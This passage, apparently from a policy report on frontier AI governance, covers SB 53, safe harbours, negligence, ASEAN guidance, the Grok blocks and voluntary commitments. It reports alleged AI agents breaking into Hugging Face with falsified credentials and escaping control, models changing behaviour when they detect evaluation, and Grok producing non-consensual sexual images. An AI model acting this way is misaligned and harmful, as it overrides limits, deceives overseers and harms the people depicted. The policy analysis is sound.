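The first public dispute came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that under the framework this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving or sabotaging its developers, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if a high-risk model could also work autonomously for long periods, and that its tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex could not.

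*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The company also admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. California's attorney general would not say whether there was an investigation.

Because of SB 53, the dispute was about whether OpenAI had broken the law as well as a promise. But how strictly the law binds a company depends on the wording of the company's own framework. A developer that expects a regulator to enforce every sentence has good reason to write vaguely. It can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law sets a low bar because a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it.

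New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. An Illinois law, SB 315, takes effect at the same time and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could settle some disputes that outsiders can't. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, for example, an auditor might have checked how OpenAI's staff interpreted the disputed clause before the launch.

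None of the three laws requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed it.

The penalties are also small for a frontier developer. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, and the RAISE Act allows the same for a first offence. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, and completing the tests its own framework requires would delay a launch by 30 days, at a cost of $5 million a day. The delay would cost $150 million, while the penalty for a single first violation would be at most $1 million.

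| | Cost of the delay | Maximum penalty for one violation | Chance of the maximum penalty needed to make delay cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $150 million | $1 million | Impossible, even at 100% |
| EU | $150 million | $600 million | 25% |

These figures leave out damage to a company's reputation, and a prosecutor might allege several violations. But the state laws probably influence releases mainly by exposing what developers do. Employees, journalists and competitors can compare a launch with the developer's published framework, and SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers. California is also preparing to use its enforcement powers. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that the attorney general's office plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

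### Safe harbours for using a named standard

A safe harbour protects a company from some legal consequences if it has followed a recognised standard. Ohio introduced one for cybersecurity in 2018. A business there can defend itself against certain lawsuits over a data breach by proving that its security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as the one published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. Following a framework remains voluntary, but a business that doesn't follow one can't use this defence.

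NIST published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 and a supplement on generative AI in 2024. The framework recommends that organisations assign responsibility for AI risks, identify and measure those risks, and act on the results, but it sets no pass mark.

Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, a company can avoid liability if it discovers a violation through its own testing, including red-teaming. The same defence covers violations discovered through an internal review if the company substantially complies with the generative AI supplement or another recognised framework. Colorado wrote a comparable defence into its 2024 AI law, but legislators postponed the law before any company could use the defence.

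Suppose a company in Austin makes a companion chatbot, and its red team finds that certain prompts lead the chatbot to encourage self-harm. The company records the finding and fixes the fault. If the Texas attorney general later investigates, the company can use those records to support a defence it would not have if it had never tested. The attorney general must also give the company 60 days to fix the problem before suing.

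The reward for testing is modest, however, because the main prohibitions in the Texas law depend on intent. The state would have to show that the company aimed to encourage self-harm, and a company that had tested for the fault and repaired it would be unlikely to lose on that point even without the safe harbour. Ohio's safe harbour gives businesses more reason to adopt a standard because it protects them from a greater legal risk. A careless business can face an expensive lawsuit over a data breach even if it intended no harm.

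A safe harbour also rewards documentation more reliably than it rewards safety. A company that wants the protection will keep minutes, risk registers and test logs because it will have to prove compliance. Unless the standard also specifies when to hold a product back, the company can keep excellent records and still release the product on the planned date.

### Public purchasing conditions

Governments can make a voluntary standard binding on their suppliers without passing a law. Since 2014 the UK government has required suppliers to hold a Cyber Essentials certificate for many contracts that involve personal data, though the certificate is voluntary for other businesses. It covers basic protections such as software updates and access controls.

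Suppose a health ministry in Southeast Asia wants a chatbot to advise patients whether to see a doctor. Its tender could require a report from an accredited tester, at least 98% accuracy on cases written by local doctors, and a new test whenever the supplier changes the underlying model. A bidder that scores 94% must improve its chatbot or lose the bid. If the winner later replaces the model without retesting, the ministry can suspend payment. The contract makes Singapore's testing method binding and adds a pass mark, which the toolkit lacks.

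Under the US False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly deceives the federal government about its compliance with contract requirements may owe three times the government's losses. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million, without admitting liability, to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements. A developer that submitted a falsely favourable test report with a bid would run a similar risk.

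A purchasing condition covers only what the government buys, so the bidder that scored 94% could still sell its chatbot to private clinics. The buyer also decides the condition's purpose, which may not be safety. In July 2025 a US executive order required federal agencies to buy only language models that met principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". Developers have a commercial reason to comply with such terms, but compliance would not show whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

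### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. Although SB 53 was in force, the claims rely on much older and broader laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Voluntary safety statements are still central to the case.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face told it. According to the complaint, OpenAI removed safeguards from experimental models while assuring the public that it tested them in secure environments under constant monitoring. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during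 testing.

In *Vinyas's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vinyas (2026) sets out the legal theory for three claims against OpenAI. The deception claim is that OpenAI made misleading statements about safety and that its agents used stolen or falsified credentials. The unfairness claim is that it developed highly capable models without safeguards to match the risk. The nuisance claim is that unsafe testing endangers anyone with a device connected to the internet, whether or not they use ChatGPT.

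California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from those practices. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation, so the total depends heavily on how the court counts violations. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would come to $200,000. If it counted a misleading statement once for each of a million Californian customers, they could reach $2.5 billion.

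OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. A spokesman said the company had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The allegations remain unproven, and the case was at an early stage in early December. One commenter on Vinyas's post doubted the case would move fast enough to matter unless the state sought a preliminary injunction, a temporary order before trial.

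Other states have also sued OpenAI. Florida filed first, on 1 June, alleging deceptive trade practices, negligence and public nuisance, among other claims. It seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight coordinated suits that followed on 14 October. Most of the other states' cases focus on harm to ChatGPT users, but Vinyas notes that some go further than California's in the remedies they seek. At least one would halt further evaluation or development of new models until outsiders had verified the safeguards.

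An order like that would constrain deployment much more than a $1 million fine. A judge would also have to decide when a frontier model was safe enough, probably with the help of whatever voluntary standards existed at the time. Courts may well be reluctant to issue one, especially before a trial.

### Test results as evidence

To decide whether a company was negligent, a court asks whether the company took reasonable care. Following a recognised standard helps the company's case but doesn't guarantee that it will win. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the judge, Learned Hand, reasoned that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI company that doesn't test likewise cannot rely on the defence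 that its competitors don't test either.

Hand later expressed the idea as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if:

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a bank's testers find that its chatbot can leak customer records. The repair would cost $50,000. Without it, there is a 2% chance of a leak that causes $5 million of harm, an expected loss of $100,000. If the bank launches without the repair and the leak occurs, the testers' report will be the strongest evidence against the bank because it proves that the bank knew of the danger. That knowledge could also support a claim for punitive damages.

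If the bank repairs the fault and tests again, the same records help it by showing a judge that it looked for problems, found one and fixed it before the launch. The bank could still lose if a different fault caused harm, but it would be much harder to prove that the bank had been reckless.

A bank that never tests has no damaging report to disclose. An injured customer would have to argue that the bank should have tested, which is hard when few banks do. Liability can therefore deter voluntary testing, particularly by companies that already intend to launch whatever the result. US courts generally don't let plaintiffs use repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, but no equivalent rule excludes a bad test result from before the accident. Companies that still test may send results through their lawyers to keep them confidential, or tell testers not to put their conclusions in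 writing.

This deterrent should weaken as testing spreads. Once most banks use a toolkit like Singapore's, a bank that doesn't will find it harder to claim that it took normal care. Legislators can also weaken the deterrent by protecting companies that find and fix their own faults, as Texas does, or by making tests compulsory so that companies can't choose to remain ignorant of their faults. Publishing test results creates a separate risk. If a company advertises a 97% safety score and leaves out a failed test, a prosecutor may treat the advertisement as deceptive even if the score is accurate.

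### The case for and against incorporation

The best argument for incorporation is that legislators can see how a standard works before they impose it, as the EU did with cyber tests for banks and the UK did with its code for connected devices. A legislature without an existing standard to draw on is more likely to require a test that nobody can carry out. The EU, for example, delayed its rules for high-risk AI systems partly because technical standards were lacking.

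Critics can fairly object that the companies being regulated often help write these standards. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* quotes Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen recommending the EU code to developers, when it appeared, as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". Developers know the most about their models, so excluding them would produce a worse code, but they also have an incentive to favor requirements they already meet. If the law then adopts those requirements, it may change little at the leading companies while adding costs for smaller ones.

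Incorporating a voluntary code into law can also weaken future voluntary promises. A developer might publish an ambitious policy while it is free to abandon it, then cut the policy to the legal minimum once a prosecutor can enforce it. The public would get a less ambitious promise that the developer is more likely to keep. This may benefit the public if the original promise was mostly for show, but not if the developer would have kept it anyway.

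Tests can become outdated even if the companies that wrote them acted in good faith. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models can detect when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour. Rost compared six ways of governing AI and argues that disclosure works for simple systems with secret methods but works less well as models become more capable than their overseers. The comparison relies on one person's ratings, and Rost acknowledges that the weak results for frontier models may reflect weak institutions rather than the models' abilities. Even so, a law that requires a particular test could make a developer publish results that are accurate but are poor evidence of how the model behaves outside the test.

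Legislators can try to keep a law current by referring to the latest version of a standard, as Texas does with NIST's supplement. That gives NIST some power over state law. In July 2025 the White House asked NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main AI framework. A similar revision of the supplement could change what a company must do to use the defence in Texas law, without a vote in the state legislature. Referring to a fixed version would prevent this, but that version's tests might be obsolete within a year. For frontier models, it would probably be better to put the duty to test and the power to delay a release in the law, and let a regulator update the tests after public consultation.

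## From ASEAN guidelines to national laws and product bans

ASEAN has no legislature, so only its members can write its guidelines into law. In 2024 it encouraged local authorities to refer to its guide when drawing up their own policies. By December 2026 Vietnam had an AI law, Thailand had a draft and Malaysia had promised a bill. Three governments had also blocked a foreign AI product, xAI's chatbot Grok, under laws that are not based on the guide.

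### What ASEAN asks of companies

The 2024 guide covers commercial uses of what ASEAN calls traditional AI, meaning systems that classify or predict. ASEAN asks a company to assess a system's risks before it collects data or builds a model, and to match human involvement to those risks. With a human in the loop, the Singaporean lender's loan officer would make each decision after seeing the model's score. With a human over the loop, the model would decide and the officer could step in. For low-risk tasks, the company may leave the human out of the loop.

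If a model is too complex to explain, ASEAN suggests other evidence of its quality. The lender could run the same loan file through its scoring model several times to see whether the score stays the same, or change only the applicant's sex to see whether the decision changes. It could also write a model card, a short document on what the model is for and how it performed in tests. But the guide does not require the lender to send these results to a regulator, let an outsider review them, or report harm that the model later causes.

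ASEAN extended the guide to generative AI in 2025 with the *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI*, written for policymakers. The expanded guide recommends what ASEAN could do as a group and leaves out recommendations to national governments.

| Subject | What ASEAN suggests exploring | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Regional benchmarks and a list of preferred tools | A required test or score |
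| Incidents | A common understanding of how to define and track them | A body that receives reports |
| Disclosure | Common facts that developers would share with deployers | A duty to share them |
| Responsibility | Forums, perhaps leading to a voluntary framework | Rules on who pays for harm |

ASEAN's advice on testing is sensible but limited. It recommends evaluating a system before it is deployed, particularly when the deployer has bought it from another company. It favours independent testers but acknowledges that there are too few of them and that reliable methods are still "a work in progress". A list of preferred tools would make companies more certain that a test was worth paying for and make testing firms easier to compare. ASEAN presents Singapore's Project Moonshot as an example but does not require anyone to use it.

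ASEAN also lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. It describes safety as reducing risks to an acceptable level and says developers or deployers may determine the details for their own use. A developer that releases an image generator with weak filters could therefore claim to have followed the guidance if it had considered the risk and judged it acceptable.

The gap in incident reporting may matter more than the gap in testing. ASEAN notes that other laws may already require companies to report data breaches and cyberattacks, and suggests that any further reporting should depend on how severe an incident is. A data protection law may require the lender to report that its assistant leaked 500 customer records, but the lender may not have to tell anyone if the assistant wrongly rejects 500 applicants because it misreads Vietnamese payslips. Regulators elsewhere in the region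 would then have no warning about a fault that could affect their own banks.

ASEAN gives frontier risks about a page, under matters for future consideration. It mentions help with weapons, cyberattacks and the loss of human control, but reports a broad consensus that current technology could not escape human constraint. That judgement is now badly out of date. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, no ASEAN text specified whom in the region a developer should notify of such an event.

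### The roadmap and the safety network

ASEAN's Responsible AI Roadmap, which runs from 2025 to 2030, would strengthen cooperation between governments. It sets out steps that members can take to build up their policies and skills. It is a work plan for governments, so a company can't breach it.

The other initiative is a planned ASEAN AI Safety Network, which Malaysia promoted while it chaired ASEAN in 2025. ASEAN leaders endorsed a declaration to establish it that October. The expanded guide had already suggested regular discussions between national AI safety institutes, partly to avoid duplicating research. The network could help small ministries that have no AI testers. For example, if Singapore's institute found that a popular model gave dangerous medical advice in Malay, it could share the prompts with Malaysia and Brunei within days.

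The network could constrain a release only if its members tested models that people in the region use and a national regulator acted on the results. ASEAN has not given the network any power over companies, but a warning from the network could still influence a health ministry about to sign a contract.

### Four national approaches

Vietnam's National Assembly passed the AI law in December 2025. Suppliers must sort each system into one of three risk classes and notify the Ministry of Science and Technology before a medium-risk or high-risk system goes into use. High-risk systems also need a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the legal requirements. An approved body must assess and certify some of these systems, while suppliers may assess the others themselves. The prime minister decides which systems go on the high-risk list.

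The Singaporean lender's compliance deadline in Vietnam depends on when it launches each system. A scoring model in service before 1 March 2026 has until September 2027 to comply, but a loan assistant launched after the law took effect must comply from the start. The authorities can still suspend an older system during the transition if they find that it could cause serious damage.

Companies must also respond to serious incidents by repairing, suspending or withdrawing the system, and report them to the authorities. Together with the power to suspend, this gives Vietnam the parts the ASEAN guide lacks. Industry has asked for an 18-month delay, which suggests companies expect compliance to take them time or money. It is too early to tell whether the assessments will stop weak products or become paperwork. That will depend largely on how precise the technical requirements are and whether enough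 competent assessors are available by 2027.

Thailand has taken longer. It published a draft decree in 2022 that sorted AI by risk, much like the EU's draft at the time, then reworked its plans. In 2025, its Electronic Transactions Development Agency released principles for comment that would let sectoral regulators decide which uses are high-risk. Foreign providers of high-risk systems would need a local representative. Thailand's act is still a draft, so these proposals could change again.

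Malaysia published voluntary national guidelines on AI, with seven principles, in September 2024. Until the promised bill reaches Parliament, the threat of legislation is the main influence on companies. A Malaysian hospital that buys a diagnostic system on a five-year contract would be wise to include a right to test it, since testing may well become a legal duty before the contract ends.

Singapore has no general AI law. It relies on voluntary frameworks and existing legislation, a mix that Liu calls the "adjacent-law model" in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog. The model works best for banks and other deployers that a capable regulator already supervises. It would be much weaker in a country whose regulators lack staff.

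### Whether the guide shaped the laws

The legally important parts of Vietnam's statute resemble the EU's AI Act much more closely than they resemble ASEAN's voluntary guide. Vietnam legislated less than two years after ASEAN published the guide, and the two texts share a good deal of vocabulary, but these facts don't establish that the guide became law.

| | ASEAN guide | Vietnam's law | EU AI Act |
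|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Binding | Binding |
| Risk classes | Company's own assessment | Three classes set by law | Classes set by law |
| Check before use | Suggested tests | Conformity assessment for high-risk systems | Conformity assessment for high-risk systems |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Duty to report | Duty to report |
| High-risk systems from abroad | No separate duty | Local contact point, sometimes a representative | Authorised representative |

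Liu compared Vietnam, Thailand, Malaysia and Singapore with the EU AI Act and found that none of the four reproduces it. They agree on principles but differ sharply on scope, risk classes, institutions, liability and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under supervision. Liu describes this as selective adaptation. Vietnam, Thailand and Malaysia also use AI legislation as development policy, and Vietnam's law provides for a national fund to support the technology.

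Liu treats the ASEAN guides as a voluntary floor beneath the national laws. Their principles closely match those in texts from the OECD, UNESCO, the UN General Assembly and APEC. A Vietnamese drafter who wrote that AI should be transparent could have taken the idea from any of them, so shared principles are weak evidence that the guides influenced anyone.

Timing is a better test of the guide's influence. Thailand's first draft came out more than a year before the guide, and Malaysia's seven principles also predate it, having appeared in the national AI roadmap for 2021 to 2025. South Korea and Kazakhstan, which are not ASEAN members, passed broad AI laws within the 12 months before Vietnam did. Governments were evidently legislating for reasons that had little to do with ASEAN, and Vietnam would probably have passed some kind of AI law without the guide.

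Singapore's national frameworks have influenced the ASEAN guides more clearly than the guides have influenced national laws. The 2024 guide has the same four main parts as Singapore's 2019 Model AI Governance Framework, and the 2025 guide has the same nine headings as Singapore's May 2024 framework for generative AI. Singapore thus turned its voluntary approach into a regional text within months, but it has been less successful in persuading its neighbours to keep their own rules voluntary.

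The guide may still have helped smaller ministries that had no draft of their own, and a shared vocabulary makes later cooperation easier. Evidence of a stronger effect would be a national law that used a test or definition found only in the ASEAN texts, or an official account in which drafters said they had relied on those texts. Liu's comparison includes neither. If members eventually adopt a common list of testing tools and national regulators then accept the results, there would be a much stronger case that ASEAN shaped the law.

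### The Digital Economy Framework Agreement

DEFA is binding, unlike the guides, but its main purpose is trade rather than regulating AI. Ranosa-Joshi (2026) reports in *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes* that policymakers hope it will help raise the region's digital economy to as much as US$2 trillion by 2030, about double its projected size on current trends.

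ASEAN's June statement on the end of the negotiations lists AI as an emerging technology, alongside subjects such as digital identity, electronic payments and competition policy (ASEAN, 2026). The official summary in Nuval (2026) presents AI as a way to encourage innovation. Singapore's deputy prime minister hopes to start with projects on digital payments, business identities and electronic trade documents, according to Cepeda. None of these descriptions mentions a duty to test an AI system, report an incident or keep an unsafe product off the market. The agreement most likely commits governments to cooperate on AI, as their negotiating mandate proposed.

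One provision could even make AI harder to regulate. *ASEAN Set To Sign Digital Economy Agreement In November* (Abu Hassan, 2026) reports that, according to Singapore's trade ministry, the agreement covers the protection of source code, the instructions that programmers write. Trade agreements with such clauses usually forbid governments from demanding a foreign company's source code as a condition of selling in their countries, though they often make exceptions for regulators and courts.

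The breadth of the exception in DEFA will affect what inspectors can examine. Suppose Malaysia investigates why a foreign hiring system rejects older applicants. An inspector could ask to see the code if the exception covers investigations, but would otherwise have to rely on black-box tests. Those tests would be enough for most AI applications, since a model's behaviour depends mainly on its training and the code reveals little. But an inspector might need the code to discover, for example, that a developer had programmed its system to behave differently during tests.

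It is also uncertain whether a government could bring a formal case over AI. Tech for Good Institute's *Unveiling the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement* explains that ASEAN instruments called agreements usually create binding obligations, and that members can take breaches to dispute settlement. But trade agreements commonly exempt chapters with weaker commitments from dispute settlement, and a promise to cooperate is hard to breach anyway. Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *What ASEAN's New Digital Architecture Means for Canada*, written before the signing, predicted that DEFA would depend more on coordination, training and phased implementation than on formal disputes.

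ASEAN's members have had a formal procedure for economic disputes since 1996 but have preferred to negotiate. Only governments can use the procedure, so a borrower in Hanoi who lost a loan because of a faulty model could not use it against the lender or the developer.

The agreement should take effect on 13 May 2027, replacing a 2019 electronic commerce agreement, but some countries have further steps to complete. A Philippine official told BusinessWorld in March 2026 that members would need domestic approval after signing and that the Philippines would have to ratify the text. According to Radar Digital's *ASEAN signs DEFA agreement for digital trade and payments* (2026), Timor-Leste took part in the ceremony but must finish separate accession procedures, and the agreement has national exceptions for privacy, business confidentiality and security.

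DEFA could still make testing more useful. Its flexible timetable could allow Singapore, Malaysia and Vietnam to accept the same test report before other members are ready. They would need to decide this separately, which DEFA makes easier but does not guarantee.

### The Grok blocks of January 2026

Online content regulators imposed Southeast Asia's most direct restriction on a frontier developer's product. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to edit photographs of real people, mostly women, into sexual images. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

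On 3 and 8 January, Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X and xAI, which by then belonged to the same group. It considered their replies inadequate because the companies relied mainly on users to report harmful images after Grok had made them. On 9 January, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. The next day Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, and Malaysia followed on 11 January.

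| | Blocked | Legal basis | Restored | Grounds for restoring access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | 2020 ministerial regulation on electronic system operators | 1 February | Letter from X listing its measures |
| Malaysia | 11 January | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | 23 January | Regulator's confirmation that X had added safeguards |
| Philippines | About 15 January | Laws on cybercrime and child sexual abuse material | 21 January | Undertaking by xAI to remove image-manipulation features |

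The Indonesian regulation prohibits online services from containing prohibited content or helping to spread it, and the ministry can cut off access to those that do. Malaysia's Act makes it an offence to send obscene material over a network. None of these rules mentions AI testing. The governments pointed to illegal images that anyone could see, and they did not have to prove that xAI had tested Grok badly.

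X went further on 14 January, saying that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for subscribers. It also said it would stop users from generating such images of real people in places where they were illegal. Because this second measure depended on local law, a voluntary guide that discouraged the same images would not have triggered it.

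These changes can't be attributed to Southeast Asia alone. Britain's online safety regulator opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on the same day as X's new policy. India and the European Commission were also pressing the company. Any of them could have caused X to act, and the British and Californian authorities could threaten much larger penalties. The first change, on 9 January, came before any country had blocked Grok.

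Asian pressure is more clearly responsible for the measures that each government negotiated to end its block. The effect of the blocks themselves is even clearer. The Indonesian ministry's order kept Indonesians from using Grok normally for 22 days. This restriction meets every part of this reference's test for a constraint except that no voluntary framework caused it. In their public explanations, the three governments relied on national law and did not cite the ASEAN guides or a toolkit result.

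Indonesia, the Philippines and Malaysia restored access mostly based on assurances. X wrote to the Indonesian ministry describing its measures, and the ministry restored access conditionally, with continued checks and the threat of another block. The Philippine authorities relied on a promise from xAI and said they would monitor whether the company kept it. Malaysia went somewhat further and said it had confirmed the new safeguards, but it did not publish a test method or a score.

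There was good reason to want a test. Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tried Grok in mid-January and again late in the month, after two of the three Asian governments had restored access. It still produced sexualised images for most of their prompts, sometimes after they had said that the person in the photograph did not consent. Because the reporters were not in Southeast Asia, their results do not prove that X broke its promises there, but they do show that announcing new safeguards was poor evidence of how well those safeguards worked.

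A regulator could have made restoring access to Grok depend on a fairly simple test. Testers might have sent 300 requests to undress consenting adults in photographs, written in Indonesian, Malay, Filipino and English. If Grok refused all 300, its true failure rate would probably be below 1%. That would be much better than before, but if users made 100,000 such requests a day, a rate just under 1% could still produce almost 1,000 images daily. The regulator would therefore need to repeat the test with more prompts after restoring access.

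The tests for undesirable content in Singapore's Starter Kit could have provided some of the method, but they are for applications that generate text. A regulator in Jakarta had no ready-made regional test for an image generator. The episode would be a good starting point for developing one.

### Leverage over developers abroad

The direct cost of a block can be small. Suppose a chatbot has 5 million users in Indonesia, of whom 2% pay $8 a month. It would earn $800,000 a month there, so a 22-day block would cost it less than $600,000, which a large developer could absorb. But when several countries act within a week, investors and regulators elsewhere take notice, and that may cost the company much more. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines together have over 400 million people, and their blocks helped keep Grok in the news while other governments decided what to do.

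Indonesia has used access to its market this way before. In July 2022 it blocked the payment service PayPal, the games platform Steam and several other services because their owners had not registered under the same 2020 regulation. The ministry had to reopen PayPal temporarily so customers could reach their money, but PayPal and Steam both registered within days because registration was cheap. The result might have been different if Indonesia had demanded an expensive change to their products worldwide.

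The PayPal case also shows that blocking a useful service hurts a government's own citizens, which makes a long block hard to sustain. If a thousand Indonesian companies had built their customer service on one foreign model, the ministry would hesitate to cut it off. Governments have the most leverage while a product is popular enough to matter to its developer but not yet essential to local businesses, and for frontier models that period may be short.

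Physical goods are easier to control than software because they pass through customs. Indonesia banned sales of Apple's iPhone 16 in October 2024 because the phone did not meet a local content rule, and lifted the ban after Apple agreed in February 2025 to invest in the country. With software, internet providers can block a website, but many people get around the block with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country.

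People who want to make abusive images have a strong reason to get around a network block. A bank or hospital will usually obey it because it needs a reliable and lawful service. Network blocking therefore works better against deployers, who are also the easiest to regulate by other means, than against determined individuals.

Duties on local deployers are a more precise tool. Vietnam can require a hospital to assess a diagnostic system before using it, whoever built the underlying model, and the hospital cannot relocate to avoid the rule. But many people in the region use foreign chatbots directly, with no local deployer to regulate. X offered Grok directly to users in Malaysia, so the regulator there could only deal with the company or block the service.

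Once a company in Manila has copied a downloadable model onto its own computers, the developer can't withdraw it and a network block would do nothing. A government can still regulate whoever deploys the model, and local testers can examine it more thoroughly than one they reach only over the internet. The region has a growing number of these models. AI Singapore's SEA-LION family covers 11 languages used in Southeast Asia, and in 2025 AI Singapore released a version built on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Testing SEA-LION could reveal faults inherited from Qwen, but Alibaba would not have to fix them.

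Developers can also respond to strict rules by withholding their products. In July 2024 Meta said it would not offer its next multimodal model in the EU because it considered the regulations there unpredictable. A company willing to forgo part of the European market may well decide that releasing a product in Laos or Cambodia does not justify the cost of a local test. Withholding a product does constrain deployment, and sometimes it will protect people from a dangerous model. But it may also leave a clinic with an older model that makes more mistakes, or encourage its staff to use the newer one unofficially.

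Countries can reduce this risk by acting together. Suppose a test in local languages costs a developer $3 million, and the developer expects $1 million in profit from each of six countries. It would not pay for a separate test in any of them, but it would pay for one test that all six accepted. ASEAN is better suited to arranging this than to punishing anyone, because countries can recognise one another's results voluntarily and gain from doing so.

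Even acting together, Southeast Asian governments can't make a laboratory in California keep its experimental agents properly isolated, although an escaped agent could attack a hospital in Bangkok as easily as one in Boston. In September 2026 Singapore proposed a United Nations convention on AI safety, which could bind the governments that do have power over the laboratories. The convention would have force only in countries that ratified it, so its effect on frontier developers would depend largely on whether the United States and China joined. It would also take years, judging by other UN treaties.

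### Flexible guidance and binding rules

Fong favors flexible guidance because ASEAN's members differ too widely in capacity for a more ambitious text to work. A binding regional rule would also need every member's consent, so it would probably require little more than the most reluctant government could accept. A guide allows Vietnam to legislate and Singapore to rely on its existing regulators. Liu concludes that this arrangement is working largely as designed, with shared minimum standards and different national regimes built on them, and sees making those regimes work together as the next task.

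Testing methods also change faster than statutes. The assessment that Vietnam requires in 2027 may suit chatbots better than the agents companies deploy by then, whereas governments can revise guidance without returning to parliament. Guidance also helps smaller companies, since a start-up in Phnom Penh may be unable to pay for a certificate. Many of the region's leaders want AI to spread faster. In *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*, Baharudin (2026) reports that helping more businesses adopt AI will be a major priority for Singapore when it chairs ASEAN in 2027.

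The case for binding rules is that flexible guidance did not keep Grok's image editing out of the region. ASEAN had been asking developers to consider safety since 2024, but xAI released the feature anyway and restricted it only after governments threatened or used legal powers. The EU's stricter, binding laws did not prevent the release there either. But regulators with legal powers could respond within days of seeing the harm, while ASEAN had no one who could respond.

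Supporters of the voluntary approach could fairly cite the Grok blocks as evidence that governments can use existing laws against harms that are visible and already illegal. The argument is much weaker for hidden harms. When a credit model wrongly rejects an applicant, the applicant may never learn that a model was involved. A regulator can't block a product over a fault it doesn't know about, so it needs either a right to see test results or a duty on companies to report failures.

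Southeast Asian governments could make a few basic duties compulsory, such as reporting serious incidents and naming a local contact, and let a regulator suspend a product until it passes a new test. The choice of test could stay in guidance that ASEAN updates every year. Vietnam's law already contains most of these duties. Countries that are not ready for a full AI law could add them in a few pages to existing rules on telecommunications, consumer protection or personal data.

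## What frontier AI developers did with their voluntary commitments

Southeast Asian governments have little control over the laboratories that build frontier models, so they rely heavily on those laboratories to restrain themselves. Since 2023 developers have made public promises about testing to the White House and at an international summit in Seoul, and most leading developers have written their own safety policies. In 2026, when restraint became harder to maintain, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause if it could not make a model safe enough, while OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models.

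### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to red-team new models, share information about dangers and report publicly on what the models could do. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns during training, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The three-page text did not assign anyone to check whether the companies complied.

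*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments. A company earned a point on a question only if it had published evidence by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each of the 480 answers separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

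The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%. Scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated images and audio | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
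| Protecting model weights | 17% or 23% |

The study gives two figures for the protection of model weights because its abstract lists the software company Palantir among the companies that scored zero, while its detailed results list Palantir with full marks. Protection of model weights ranks last with either figure. The top score is inflated because companies that made no images or audio received the full score for marking them.

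Only seven of the 16 companies showed that they had red-teamed their own models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk area named in the commitments.

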